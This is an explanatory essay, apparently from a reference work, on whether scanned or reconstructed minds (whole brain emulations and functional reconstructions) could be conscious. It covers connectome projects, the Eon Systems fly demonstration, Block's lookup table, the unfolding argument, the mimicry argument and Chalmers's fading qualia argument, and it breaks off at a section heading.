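# Could a scanned and reconstructed mind be conscious, and what would consciousness without memory amount to?

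## What is a scanned-and-reconstructed mind, and what would it mean for it to be conscious?

A scanned-and-reconstructed mind is a computer program that reproduces a particular person's mind, built from measurements of their brain or records of their life. Making one is usually called mind uploading, and any such program, however it is made, is called a software copy. None exists, and researchers have not yet convincingly emulated even a worm with about 300 nerve cells. Philosophers still discuss the possibility because it makes an old question concrete: if a computer could do everything a brain does, would it experience anything?

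### Three ways of making a copy

Whole brain emulation starts with a map of a particular brain's cells and the connections between them. Software then reproduces how these parts act on one another, at a chosen level of detail. It could treat each neuron, or nerve cell, as a simple unit, or model the brain down to single molecules. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes the form that many people expect to come first, which destroys the original brain. Technicians freeze the brain, record layer by layer where its neurons lie and how they connect, and load the result into a computer model.

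In functional reconstruction, researchers record a brain's activity and fit software to the recordings until it predicts them, without using a map of the brain's wiring. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, describes a small example in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. A team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could then predict the animals' nerve activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

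Stanford University announced a human project of this type in November 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team intends to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. The main instruments are functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which detects the magnetic fields of the brain's electrical currents. Functional MRI cannot resolve individual neurons, and data pooled from a hundred people are better suited to modeling human brains in general than to copying any one participant's.

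A copy might also be built from records that a person leaves behind. Chalmers calls this reconstructive uploading, and the records he lists include medical scans, genetic samples, video, writings and the testimony of people who knew the person. He thinks a superintelligent AI might be able to reconstruct much of the person from them, since the general structure of human brains already rules out most possibilities. Without brain scans, the result is a functional reconstruction fitted to behaviour. The trouble is that a diary or a video contains so little information. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the stored trace or report that there was none. Whether a copy must work like the brain inside,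 or need only behave like the person, is a separate dispute.

### The steps of an emulation

To emulate a brain, researchers would have to preserve it, image it, trace its wiring, assign properties to its cells, run the resulting model and connect it to a body or a virtual world. They have completed most of these steps with the fruit fly. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from the map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes how.

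Laboratory staff first preserve the dead animal's brain with chemicals, set it in resin and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs every slice, producing petabytes of images. Software then follows each nerve fibre through thousands of slices and rebuilds the three-dimensional shape of the cells. It sometimes fuses two neurons into one or cuts a branch short, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. Hundreds of researchers and volunteers made these corrections for FlyWire, which mapped the brain of an adult female fly. The finished map, called a connectome, is a complete diagram of the neurons and the synapses, the points where they pass signals to one another.

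A connectome does not yet compute anything. It gives the number of contacts between two cells but leaves out how strong a signal each contact carries, how the contact changes with learning, and what happens when a chemical such as octopamine washes through the tissue. Modellers have to supply these things. In a model that a group at Berkeley published in 2024, each fly neuron collects incoming current, leaks some of it away, fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, and resets. The standard equation for such a cell is

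τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

where V is the cell's voltage, V_rest the voltage it settles at when nothing arrives, I the incoming current, R the resistance of the membrane and τ the time the cell takes to respond. The wiring and the number of contacts came from the map. Another program had predicted from the images whether each synapse excites or inhibits. The thresholds, response times and resistances were the same for every neuron in the brain, because nobody can measure them cell by cell.

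Even so, when the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread over a few synapses to a motor neuron called MN9, which in a living fly extends the proboscis to feed. When they tested the model's predictions by activating the corresponding neurons in live flies with light, some held and others failed.

Zanichelli and colleagues would also record the living brain before the animal dies. These recordings supply the firing rates and synaptic strengths that the map lacks, and researchers can later check the running model against them. The last step, giving the model a body, also helps with checking. If the model receives light, sound and touch and moves limbs in response, its errors can show in its behavior.

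How much biology all this must include remains open. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion essay to the report, lists five requirements: a wiring diagram, some of the brain's non-neuronal cells, modulating systems such as hormones, accurate activity, and plasticity, meaning that activity changes the wiring. No existing model has all of these. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a set of interviews at MIT, doctoral student Jeffrey Brown says researchers have not agreed on what would be good enough.

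### How far the work had got by late 2026

The table shows the state of the work on the five animals that most of it focuses on. The fly's neuron count comes from Троицкий вариант — Наука, and the neuron counts and brain models for mouse and human come from Asimov Press. The other figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded, cell by cell | Furthest model |
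|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, in about ten individuals | about half the neurons at once | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged; corrections under way in 2025 | about 80% of the brain | single circuits, such as the one that holds the eyes steady |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in the female brain | complete, female and male | tens of thousands of neurons | whole brain, with simplified neurons |
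| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | about a million neurons in the cortex | parts of regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | tiny volumes, in patients only | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

The worm has been harder to simulate. Its first wiring diagram dates from 1986, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has been building a digital worm since 2011. The best recent model, BAAIWorm, reproduces a zigzag crawl towards a chemical and little else. Researchers found one reason when they stimulated neurons one at a time and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring diagram would not predict, because the worm's neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance from any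 synapse. Davy Deng, another of the McGovern Institute's interviewees, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. But the fly model shows that it can hold much of the information needed, at least for simple reflexes.

The larval zebrafish has a transparent head, so researchers can observe activity in most of its brain with a microscope. But the usual method takes between one and thirty pictures a second, too slow to detect individual nerve impulses, and the fish has to be held still. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

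Expert estimates of how long a full wiring map of the mouse brain would take differ widely. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated up to 17 years, with human proofreading alone costing 7 to 21 billion dollars. The McGovern Institute gives 10 to 15 years. An Asimov Press essay suggests that five years and 100 million dollars could now be enough, thanks to a technique that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and better tracing software. These projections come from people who want the work to happen, and the map would be only one part of what a reconstruction would need.

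Researchers have mapped about a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex and fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons they identified in it. Images of an entire human brain at the necessary resolution would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China ran a simulation with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain time. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. The simulation therefore demonstrated computing power but did not copy the author's brain.

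Measurement limits brain emulation more than hardware does. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report's materials, reaches that conclusion for brains of every size. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick that argues the same for human brains. According to the summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars per project.

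### The fly that Eon Systems said it had uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, published a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned its head and fed while dots representing its brain flickered alongside. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced in a post that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* repeated the claim and gave a figure of over 125,000 neurons.

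The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* criticizes the demonstration. Eon joined the Berkeley brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, the software activated the matching sensory neurons and ran the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then read the activity of a small, hand-picked set of neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and turned this into an instruction such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers in the body model, which could already walk, produced the movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, and Eon's system contained none of them. The essay argues that a three-line script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and produce much the same video.

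An experiment soon gave this objection some weight. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington attached the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, which it did. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that any random network joined to the body in this way might do as well. The Transmitter says Eon joined its parts using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, but the essay describes links chosen by hand to controllers trained beforehand. Either way, the test is to replace the fly's wiring with random wiring and see whether the behaviour gets worse.

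Eon itself published many of these limits, in a technical post that far fewer people read. Its head of engineering, Philip Shiu, was first author of the Berkeley model and a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. He told The Transmitter that the result was not "a full blown copy of a fly". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, an Eon adviser, said publicly that he had advised against using the word "uploaded" without very good evidence.

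A second wave followed in September 2026, when Google and Janelia released a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord with over 166,000 neurons. Leong (2026) recounts in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that programmers had connected it to video games, including Doom and Super Mario 64, within days. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He also stated flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He could check the first claim by reading code, but there is no comparable way to check whether a virtual fly brain is conscious.

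### What "conscious" means

Chalmers uses the now-standard definition that a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. There is something it is like to taste coffee or have a toothache, and presumably nothing it is like to be a teaspoon. This is phenomenal consciousness, also called experience. Access consciousness is different. Information is access-conscious when a system can use it to reason, to report and to control what it does. A driver who sees a red light has access to that information because she can brake, mention the light to a passenger and work out that she will be late. How the red looks to her is phenomenal. In ordinary human life the two nearly always occur together, so it is easy to infer one from the other. With a software copy, that inference would assume the point in question. Engineers could verify access by watching what the program does with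 its information, but, as Chalmers remarks, nobody has a "consciousness meter" to detect experience.

Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant quality that some experiences have. A toothache has negative valence, and the relief when it stops has positive valence. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as a dog does. Valence is relevant to moral status because a being that can suffer plainly has something at stake in how others treat it. Philosophers disagree about whether experience without valence would be enough for moral status.

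Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role, not by the material that fills the role. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state injury tends to cause and that in turn tends to cause distress, withdrawal and the wish for it to stop. A system running on a silicon chip would therefore be in pain if one of its states filled that whole role. Biological theorists deny this and hold that consciousness depends on living tissue. Chalmers argues that if they are right, no upload (a software copy of a mind) can be conscious, and that if the functionalists are right, a good enough upload almost certainly can be. He favours functionalism, partly on the ground that nobody understands how either silicon or neurons could produce experience.

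We can ask whether a copy is conscious without settling whether it is the same person as the original. In Chalmers's example, a molecule-for-molecule twin would have the same kinds of experience as its original but would still be a different person.

### Memory, and three copies that lack it

Psychologists divide memory into several kinds, and a copy could have some without the others. Working memory holds information for seconds while a person uses it, such as a phone number they are about to dial. Episodic memory is memory of particular events a person has lived through, such as their first day at school. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France, which people usually don't remember learning. Procedural memory is memory for skills, such as riding a bicycle or typing.

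A *non-recording copy* has the original's memories but stores no new ones. A person in an alcoholic blackout is temporarily in a similar state. They may talk, joke and find the way home using what they learned before that night, yet remember nothing of the evening the next morning. Some patients with brain damage have a lasting form of this condition. Neuroscientists think that lasting memories depend on changes in synapses, so an emulation that merely left out this plasticity, as simplified brain models often do, could use old memories but form no lasting new ones. Its working memory could still function if ongoing activity, without any change in the wiring, were enough to hold a thought for a few seconds.

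A *reset copy* remembers normally while it runs, but its operators then delete it or return it to its saved starting state, much as reloading a video game from a save point erases the progress made since. A reset copy could spend a day getting to know someone and, in the evening, recall that morning's conversation. Its experience during the run need not differ from that of a copy whose operators keep its memories. This would be the easiest of the three conditions to create in software, where saving and restoring a state is routine.

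A *past-less copy* has no memories of a past and cannot form new ones. The closest ordinary experience is the second or two after waking in an unfamiliar hotel room, before a person remembers which city they are in or why they came. A past-less copy would never remember. The definition rules out episodic memory but leaves open how much else remains. With semantic and procedural memory intact, the copy could understand and answer a question, and with working memory it could follow a sentence to its end. Without these, it would have little beyond what it senses at the time.

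## Is it enough to copy what a brain does, or must the copy work the same way inside?

A functional reconstruction is fitted to what a brain or a person does, so it may produce the same results in a quite different way. The difference matters if experience depends on how a system works inside, and not only on what it does.

### What a model fitted to recordings contains

One of the largest models of this kind reproduces part of a mouse's vision. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice while the mice watched natural videos. The mice had their heads clamped but could walk on a treadmill. Six or seven times a second, a microscope measured the calcium in the neurons, which rises when they fire.

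The team's model has four parts. One uses eye tracking to work out what the mouse could see, and another estimates the animal's state from its running and pupil size. A large "core" turns the video into visual features, and a readout combines these to predict the activity of each recorded neuron. The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, froze it, and fitted only the smaller parts to each new animal.

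The researchers tested the model on videos it had not been trained on and correlated its predicted responses with the recorded ones. They scaled the result so that 1 is the best any model could do, given the noise in the recordings. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, the median neuron scored above 0.65. Squaring that figure suggests that the model accounts for roughly 42% of the predictable variation. After 16 minutes of natural video from a new mouse, the model also scored above 0.55 on drifting striped patterns, which had not appeared in its training.

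The result is a functional map that predicts what the mouse's neurons will do from what the mouse sees and how it is behaving. It contains much less about how the neurons do it. The core consists of standard machine-learning components, none of which stands for a particular cell. The modelled neurons are only outputs, so they don't affect one another. If a researcher deleted one, the rest would carry on as before, whereas in the mouse its neighbours would lose one of their inputs. Inhibitory neurons are missing because only excitatory ones carried the fluorescent marker for calcium. Wang and colleagues note that the model covers only parts of the visual system, in animals that were passively watching.

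The recordings do hold some information about anatomy. In one mouse, scientists had also mapped the tissue with an electron microscope. Using the numbers the model had learned for each neuron, the team could assign the cell to one of 11 types with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by guessing. Sorting cells into types this way is still very far from recovering a wiring diagram. Many different mechanisms could have produced the same responses, and scientists cannot tell two mechanisms apart by recording more if both would always produce identical responses.

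### Three machines that give the same answers

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, define exactly what it means for two inner states to be the same as far as behaviour goes. Take a machine that receives inputs, changes state and gives outputs. If it is in state x and then receives a string of inputs w, its output is

b_x(w) = o(δ*(x, w))

where δ*(x, w) is the state it ends up in and o is the rule that turns a state into an output. Two states x and y are equivalent, written x ~ y, when

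b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every possible w.

From outside, then, nobody could ever find a difference between them, whatever inputs they tried.

For example, a very simple machine could read a string of 0s and 1s and output, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far is even. It needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches the machine from one state to the other, and a 0 leaves the state unchanged.

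Suppose an engineer builds a four-state version that counts the 1s as 0, 1, 2, 3 and then starts again at 0. It reports "even" in states 0 and 2. Those two states differ inside the machine, but starting from either one gives the same reports whatever digits come next, so they are equivalent. States 1 and 3 are equivalent for the same reason. Merging each equivalent pair leaves the original two-state machine.

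The engineer could also do the job without a running count. For strings of exactly 20 digits, she could work out every answer in advance and store them in a table with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so the machine would only have to find the right row. Or she could lay out 20 switches in a line and use each one once, with each passing its result to the next. Once all 20 digits are in, the two-state machine, the table and the line of switches give the same answer. Kanai and Ma accept that their definition treats such systems as equivalent, provided the table and the line are large enough to cover every input. For that reason, they think the definition is too coarse to settle questions about consciousness.

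The machines respond differently when someone interferes with their insides. Suppose an experimenter holds the two-state machine's stored value at "even" from the seventh digit onwards. The machine will report "even" from then on, whatever it reads. To get the same result from the line of switches, the experimenter would have to hold all 14 switches from the seventh to the twentieth, because any switch left free would still respond to its own digit. The table has no stored value to hold, and changing one entry alters the answer to only one string.

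In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) propose a stricter standard, under which two systems should count as the same only if they also match when someone intervenes on their inner parts and measures the effects. This standard would be hard to apply to a brain. Ma and Kanai concede that researchers often struggle to reconstruct inner causal structure from a finite number of observations, but they expect scientists to reduce this problem by intervening in several ways and comparing rival descriptions. Recordings of a mouse watching videos contain no interventions on its neurons, so they provide little information for getting a model's inner causal structure right.

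### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block used a table of this kind in a 1981 paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, to attack the idea that behaving intelligently is all there is to being intelligent. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour and store them all in a machine. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would pass as intelligent for the whole hour just by looking things up. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

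Block was writing about intelligence, but his argument extends to experience. If a table of everything a particular person might say would feel nothing, then behaving like that person is not enough for consciousness.

Nobody could build such a table. The one for even and odd doubles in size with every extra binary digit. At 300 digits, less information than 40 typed characters normally take up, it would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some critics have concluded that the case is too remote for us to learn anything from it. Block answered that he was testing a claim about what intelligence is, and that a counterexample to such a claim need only be possible in principle.

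Most functionalists can accept his conclusion. They define pain by a causal role that includes relations to other mental states, which a table does not have. But this answer works only if the theory specifies the inner roles clearly enough to exclude the table. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, points out that on a purely functional reading even a giant lookup table could implement a workspace. She asks which behaviours would show that it had one, and finds that nobody has a method for answering. Albantakis works on a rival theory, integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, but her question is fair to ask of any functionalist.

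### The unfolding argument

Block's table suggests that the inner workings matter. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a science of consciousness cannot make experience depend on wiring. It argues against theories on which a network needs loops to be conscious, including IIT and recurrent processing theory. In a recurrent network, signals loop back to cells they have already passed through, while in a feedforward network they only travel onwards. The two-state machine is recurrent, and the line of 20 switches is its unfolded, feedforward version. Mathematicians have proved that feedforward networks can approximate any input-output function as closely as one likes, although they usually need many more neurons than recurrent ones.

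The argument has four premises.

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which rest in the end on what people report.
2. For any recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same input-output function.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two systems unless it measures brain activity or other inner workings.
4. Researchers cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because its relation to consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

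If defenders of the targeted theories accept that the unfolded system is conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment can support them, and Doerig and colleagues say the theory is then unscientific.

They imagine a surgeon who replaces the recurrent sound-processing areas of a patient's brain with a feedforward implant. The implant produces the same outputs from the same inputs, so the rest of the brain works as before and the patient still says that the rain sounds like music. Replacing the whole brain this way would give a "feedforward brain" that describes seeing red just as a person would. The argument also applies to what a system experiences. Doerig and colleagues explain how to build a network that reports seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it experiences the smell of ham.

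Several critics reject the fourth premise. If researchers could never use brain measurements as evidence, they argue, nearly every theory of consciousness would face the same problem, including those the argument is not meant to undermine. Other sciences allow something similar. Physicists first checked thermometers against obvious cases of hot and cold, and later trusted them where they could not judge temperature by touch.

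Albantakis objects that the unfolding argument ignores first-person experience. A healthy adult who says that she hears rain can check this against what she hears. Nobody can make that check for the substituted system, so its identical words are not equally good evidence. In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) reply that if a change of wiring can remove an experience without changing what anyone says, then experience has no influence on reports, and even sincere reports about one's own experience are unreliable. They see this as a worse problem for IIT, which takes such reports as its starting point.

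Kanai and Ma reply that unfolding preserves only a system's behaviour at its boundary. An experimenter who intervenes inside will find a difference between the original system and the unfolded one, as with the two-state machine and the line of switches. They leave open whether the difference matters for consciousness.

For copied minds, the argument is strongest as a claim about evidence. It shows that if wiring matters, no behavioural experiment could reveal that a feedforward copy of a person lacked experience. The copy might still lack experience, because a theory can be true even if nobody can test it. Doerig and colleagues conclude that consciousness must be described by what it does, but that conclusion requires assuming that experiments of this kind can reveal the truth about consciousness.

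### The same at which level?

Much of this disagreement is about how closely two systems must match. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, September 2026), a report by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, sorts theories of consciousness by the level of functional organisation each treats as critical. It distinguishes five levels, which lead to very different conclusions about whether a functional reconstruction would be conscious.

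| Level | What a copy would have to match | Would a functional reconstruction match? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | what the person says and does | yes, if the fit is good enough |
| Computational | the way information moves and changes inside, such as a broadcast to many processes | possibly, but a good fit does not guarantee it |
| Intrinsic causal structure | how the system's own parts act on one another | probably not |
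| Organismic | the processes by which a living body regulates and maintains itself | only if the makers reproduced these as well |
| Organism-environment | the continuing exchange between a body and its surroundings | only if the copy had a suitable body and world |

Some theorists also require a particular material. Chandaria and colleagues treat this as a further condition that can apply at several levels. The 2026 paper *From Maps to Metabolism* takes a position of this kind, objecting to Kanai that two systems could share the same causal organisation and still differ in what they are made of.

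A copy that matches a brain's activity, and not just its behaviour, may still fall short of the third level. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, describe three small systems that each count eight coins. The systems pass through equivalent sequences of overall states, but their parts influence one another differently, so according to IIT they would differ in experience. A reconstruction that predicted the state of every neuron at every moment could differ from the brain in the same way.

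The weight someone gives to each level can affect their conclusion as much as the evidence does. In illustrative calculations for current language models, Chandaria and colleagues obtained probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 by changing the weights and how they interpreted the evidence. They warn that these figures show how much the result depends on assumptions and are not an empirical estimate. Opinions about whether a functional reconstruction is conscious could vary just as widely, since nearly all the evidence that it is would be behavioural.

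### What the copy's own testimony is worth

Asking a copy whether it is conscious may not settle the question. Suppose engineers adjust a functional reconstruction of a woman until its answers match hers from years of conversations. She says that she is conscious when people ask her, so a well-fitted copy will say so too, whether or not it has experiences.

In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) develops this doubt into what he calls the mimicry argument. A mimic has an easily observed feature because that feature resembles one in another thing, the model, where observers take it as a sign of something further. For example, predators recognize toxic monarch butterflies by their wing pattern and avoid them. Viceroy butterflies have a similar pattern because it deters the same predators. Anyone who knows this can no longer infer from the pattern alone that a viceroy is toxic, though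 separate evidence might show that it is.

In humans, fluent talk about feelings is a reliable sign of consciousness. It is not a reliable sign in a machine designed to reproduce such talk for human listeners, because the design already explains the talk. Schwitzgebel notes that this argument removes a reason to believe the machine is conscious but gives no reason to believe it isn't. He gives AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as an example of a machine to which the argument doesn't apply. AlphaGo began by learning to predict human experts' moves, but it then improved by playing against itself, and that training rewarded winning, not resembling a human player.

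A reconstruction built to comfort a dead woman's family would closely fit Schwitzgebel's description of a mimic, but a whole brain emulation would fit it much less well. The emulation's makers copy cells and connections, and don't train it to say that it is conscious. If it does say so, the words come from a process organised like the one that produces them in the original. This makes its testimony better evidence of consciousness, though hardly conclusive for those who think that consciousness requires living tissue. The advantage shrinks if engineers tune the emulation until it talks like the original, and some tuning seems likely because a wiring map leaves out many of the values a model needs.

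A defender of functional reconstruction could object that a whole person is much harder to imitate than a wing pattern. A table of all her possible answers could not fit in the universe. Any program of manageable size that answers as she would in new situations must therefore exploit some regularity in how she thinks, and it may end up with an organisation like hers. The mouse model supports this a little, because it picked up information about cell types from activity alone. But the copy could still lack what a theory of consciousness requires, just as the line of 20 switches is compact but has no loop. Engineers therefore have good reason to look for a similar organisation inside a well-fitted copy, but they cannot assume it is there.

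The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed two tests meant to be more informative than asking a system whether it is conscious. In the first, which she devised with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, researchers prevent an AI system from learning anything about consciousness, so that it can't borrow ideas about it from humans. They then see whether the system can make sense of ideas that people seem to grasp through their own experience, such as surviving death or swapping bodies. Schneider and Turner count a pass as evidence of consciousness but draw no conclusion from a failure, since babies and most animals would fail too.

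The test's weak point is the need to isolate the system from ideas such as souls and the afterlife. Developers train language models on text full of these ideas. A copy of an adult is a harder case, because the original already had opinions about them and a faithful copy will have the same opinions. Engineers could try to remove them, but they would then be testing a different mind. Even a system that had never encountered the ideas might arrive at them without conscious experience, for example because it represented itself separately from its body.

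In Schneider's second test, surgeons replace a part of a person's brain that supports conscious experience with a chip, and the person says whether any experience has disappeared. If some has, and better chips do not restore it, that is a reason to doubt that chips of this kind can support consciousness. But as with the imagined hearing implant, if the chip sends the same signals to the rest of the brain as the original tissue did, the person will say that nothing has changed even if some experience has disappeared.

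### Why a functional reconstruction may lack memory

A recording captures brain activity, and people use very little of what they remember at any given time. A woman who watches a film in a scanner is probably not thinking about her grandmother's kitchen. Her memory of it depends on the strengths of connections between cells, which may have no noticeable effect on her brain activity until something reminds her of it. If nothing does, software fitted to the recording cannot learn what the kitchen looked like. An emulation would copy the connections whether or not she was using them, if the scan could measure their strengths.

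Longer recordings would help. The imaging planned at Stanford comes to about 140 hours per participant, and researchers could spend some of that time asking participants about their past. The software might learn whatever memories came up, but it would miss those that no question or picture prompted.

To store new memories as a brain does, a copy must also change its own connections by the right rules. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* includes how connections change over time among the things an emulation reproduces, and describes the available data as scarce and incomplete even for the worm and the fly. A fitted model can predict an hour of activity quite well without any such rules. Wang and colleagues froze the core of their mouse model after training it. The core's recurrent part could still carry information from one moment of a video to the next, but later videos did not change its connections.

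So a functional reconstruction could well have large gaps in its memory of the original's past and be unable to form new memories. This is an inference from what recordings contain and how fitted models work, since nobody has yet built a functional reconstruction of a whole person. Engineers might let it form new memories by adding a separate memory store, or by fitting the software to recordings made months apart, which it could match only by learning. Otherwise, the result would be close to a non-recording copy, or to a past-less one if the fitting had also missed the person's past. Visitors might not notice at first, since the program, like the language model trained on a diary, could invent whatever it lacked.

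## If every neuron's role is reproduced, does experience come with it?

Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that if a whole brain emulation reproduced everything each neuron does, it would have the same experiences as the original. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels.

### The principle of organisational invariance

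Chalmers concludes that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has exactly the same kinds of experience. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance.

Functional organisation is the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another. To describe it, one lists the parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each state depends on what came before. For a system with n parts, the rules could take the form

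s_i(t + 1) = f_i(s_1(t), …, s_n(t), u(t))

where s_i(t) is the state of part i at time t, u(t) is the input from outside and f_i is the rule for that part. Further rules turn the states into outputs. The description leaves out what the parts consist of. If an engineer could pair every neuron in a brain with a chip that follows the same rule, the brain and the set of chips would share an organisation. Chalmers calls such systems functional isomorphs, provided they are also in matching states at the time. A sleeping man may have the same organisation as his waking twin in every other respect, but he obviously doesn't share his twin's experiences.

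Whether a copy matches a brain depends on how finely the two are divided into parts. If a brain were divided only into its two hemispheres, many simple things would match it. Chalmers requires a division fine enough to determine everything the system would do or say in any situation, and he thinks single neurons are probably fine enough. The inner parts have to match too, so a lookup table that only reproduced the brain's behavior wouldn't qualify.

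### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers argues for the principle by assuming that it is false and looking at what follows.

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a conscious person has no experience, although each of its chips does exactly what the corresponding neuron does.
2. Imagine a series of systems between the person and the duplicate. In each one, a chip has taken over from one more neuron. It receives the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron did and sends out the same ones.
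3. Every system in the series has the same functional organisation, so they all say the same things and, as far as judgement depends on how a brain functions, make the same judgements.
4. The person has experience and the full duplicate has none. Somewhere along the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade away.
5. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron can wipe out a rich field of experience. This is implausible.
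6. If it fades, some systems in the middle are conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything they experience. This is implausible too.
7. So experience most likely stays throughout, and the duplicate is conscious after all.

Chalmers points out that if experience disappeared suddenly when one crucial neuron was replaced by a chip, a surgeon could turn the patient's experience on and off by switching between the two. The surgeon could also replace that neuron bit by bit, until a few molecules determined whether the patient had any experience. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like this.

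Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses an attempt by the philosophers Sebastián and Martínez to make the jump less strange. They imagine that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to

dH/dt = L·H + H³ − H⁵

where L goes up and down with the number of active neurons. When L is 0, vividness can hold steady at 1. As L falls, the steady value falls as well, and at L = −1/4 it is about 0.71. Below that point the only steady value is 0, so the loss of one more neuron would bring the experience to an end. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. Even if it did, H would pass through all the values between 0.71 and 0 on its way down, so the person would still go through a period of faded experience.

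To show what is wrong with fading, Chalmers imagines a man at a basketball game. The uniforms are bright red and yellow, the fans are shouting, and he has a throbbing headache. Joe, a system halfway along the series, has experience that has partly faded. He may see only a dull pink, hear a distant rumble and feel a slight twinge. Yet he exclaims at the bright colours, complains about his head, and sincerely judges that his experience is this vivid. When we fall asleep, our abilities decline as our experience fades, but Joe's abilities are intact.

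The philosopher John Searle suggests that the patient might notice the loss but be unable to say so. He describes someone who is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could have these horrified thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing what they did when the patient was thinking about basketball, and Searle is unlikely to claim that the chips are horrified.

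Some people are badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton syndrome, patients whose visual cortex no longer works insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. According to Mogensen, Ned Block finds this reply circular. Joe's judgements about his own experience are badly wrong, which looks like a malfunction. Chalmers can deny that it is one only by assuming that a mind is healthy whenever its parts play their usual roles, which a biological theorist has no reason to accept.

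I think a related worry is just as serious.

Anyone who doubts that the full duplicate is conscious already discounts its reports of experience, and the same pattern of processing produces Joe's reports. Chalmers trusts Joe because conscious, rational beings generally judge their experiences correctly, but the evidence for this generalisation comes only from beings whose brains were made entirely of living cells.

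### A switch between two circuits

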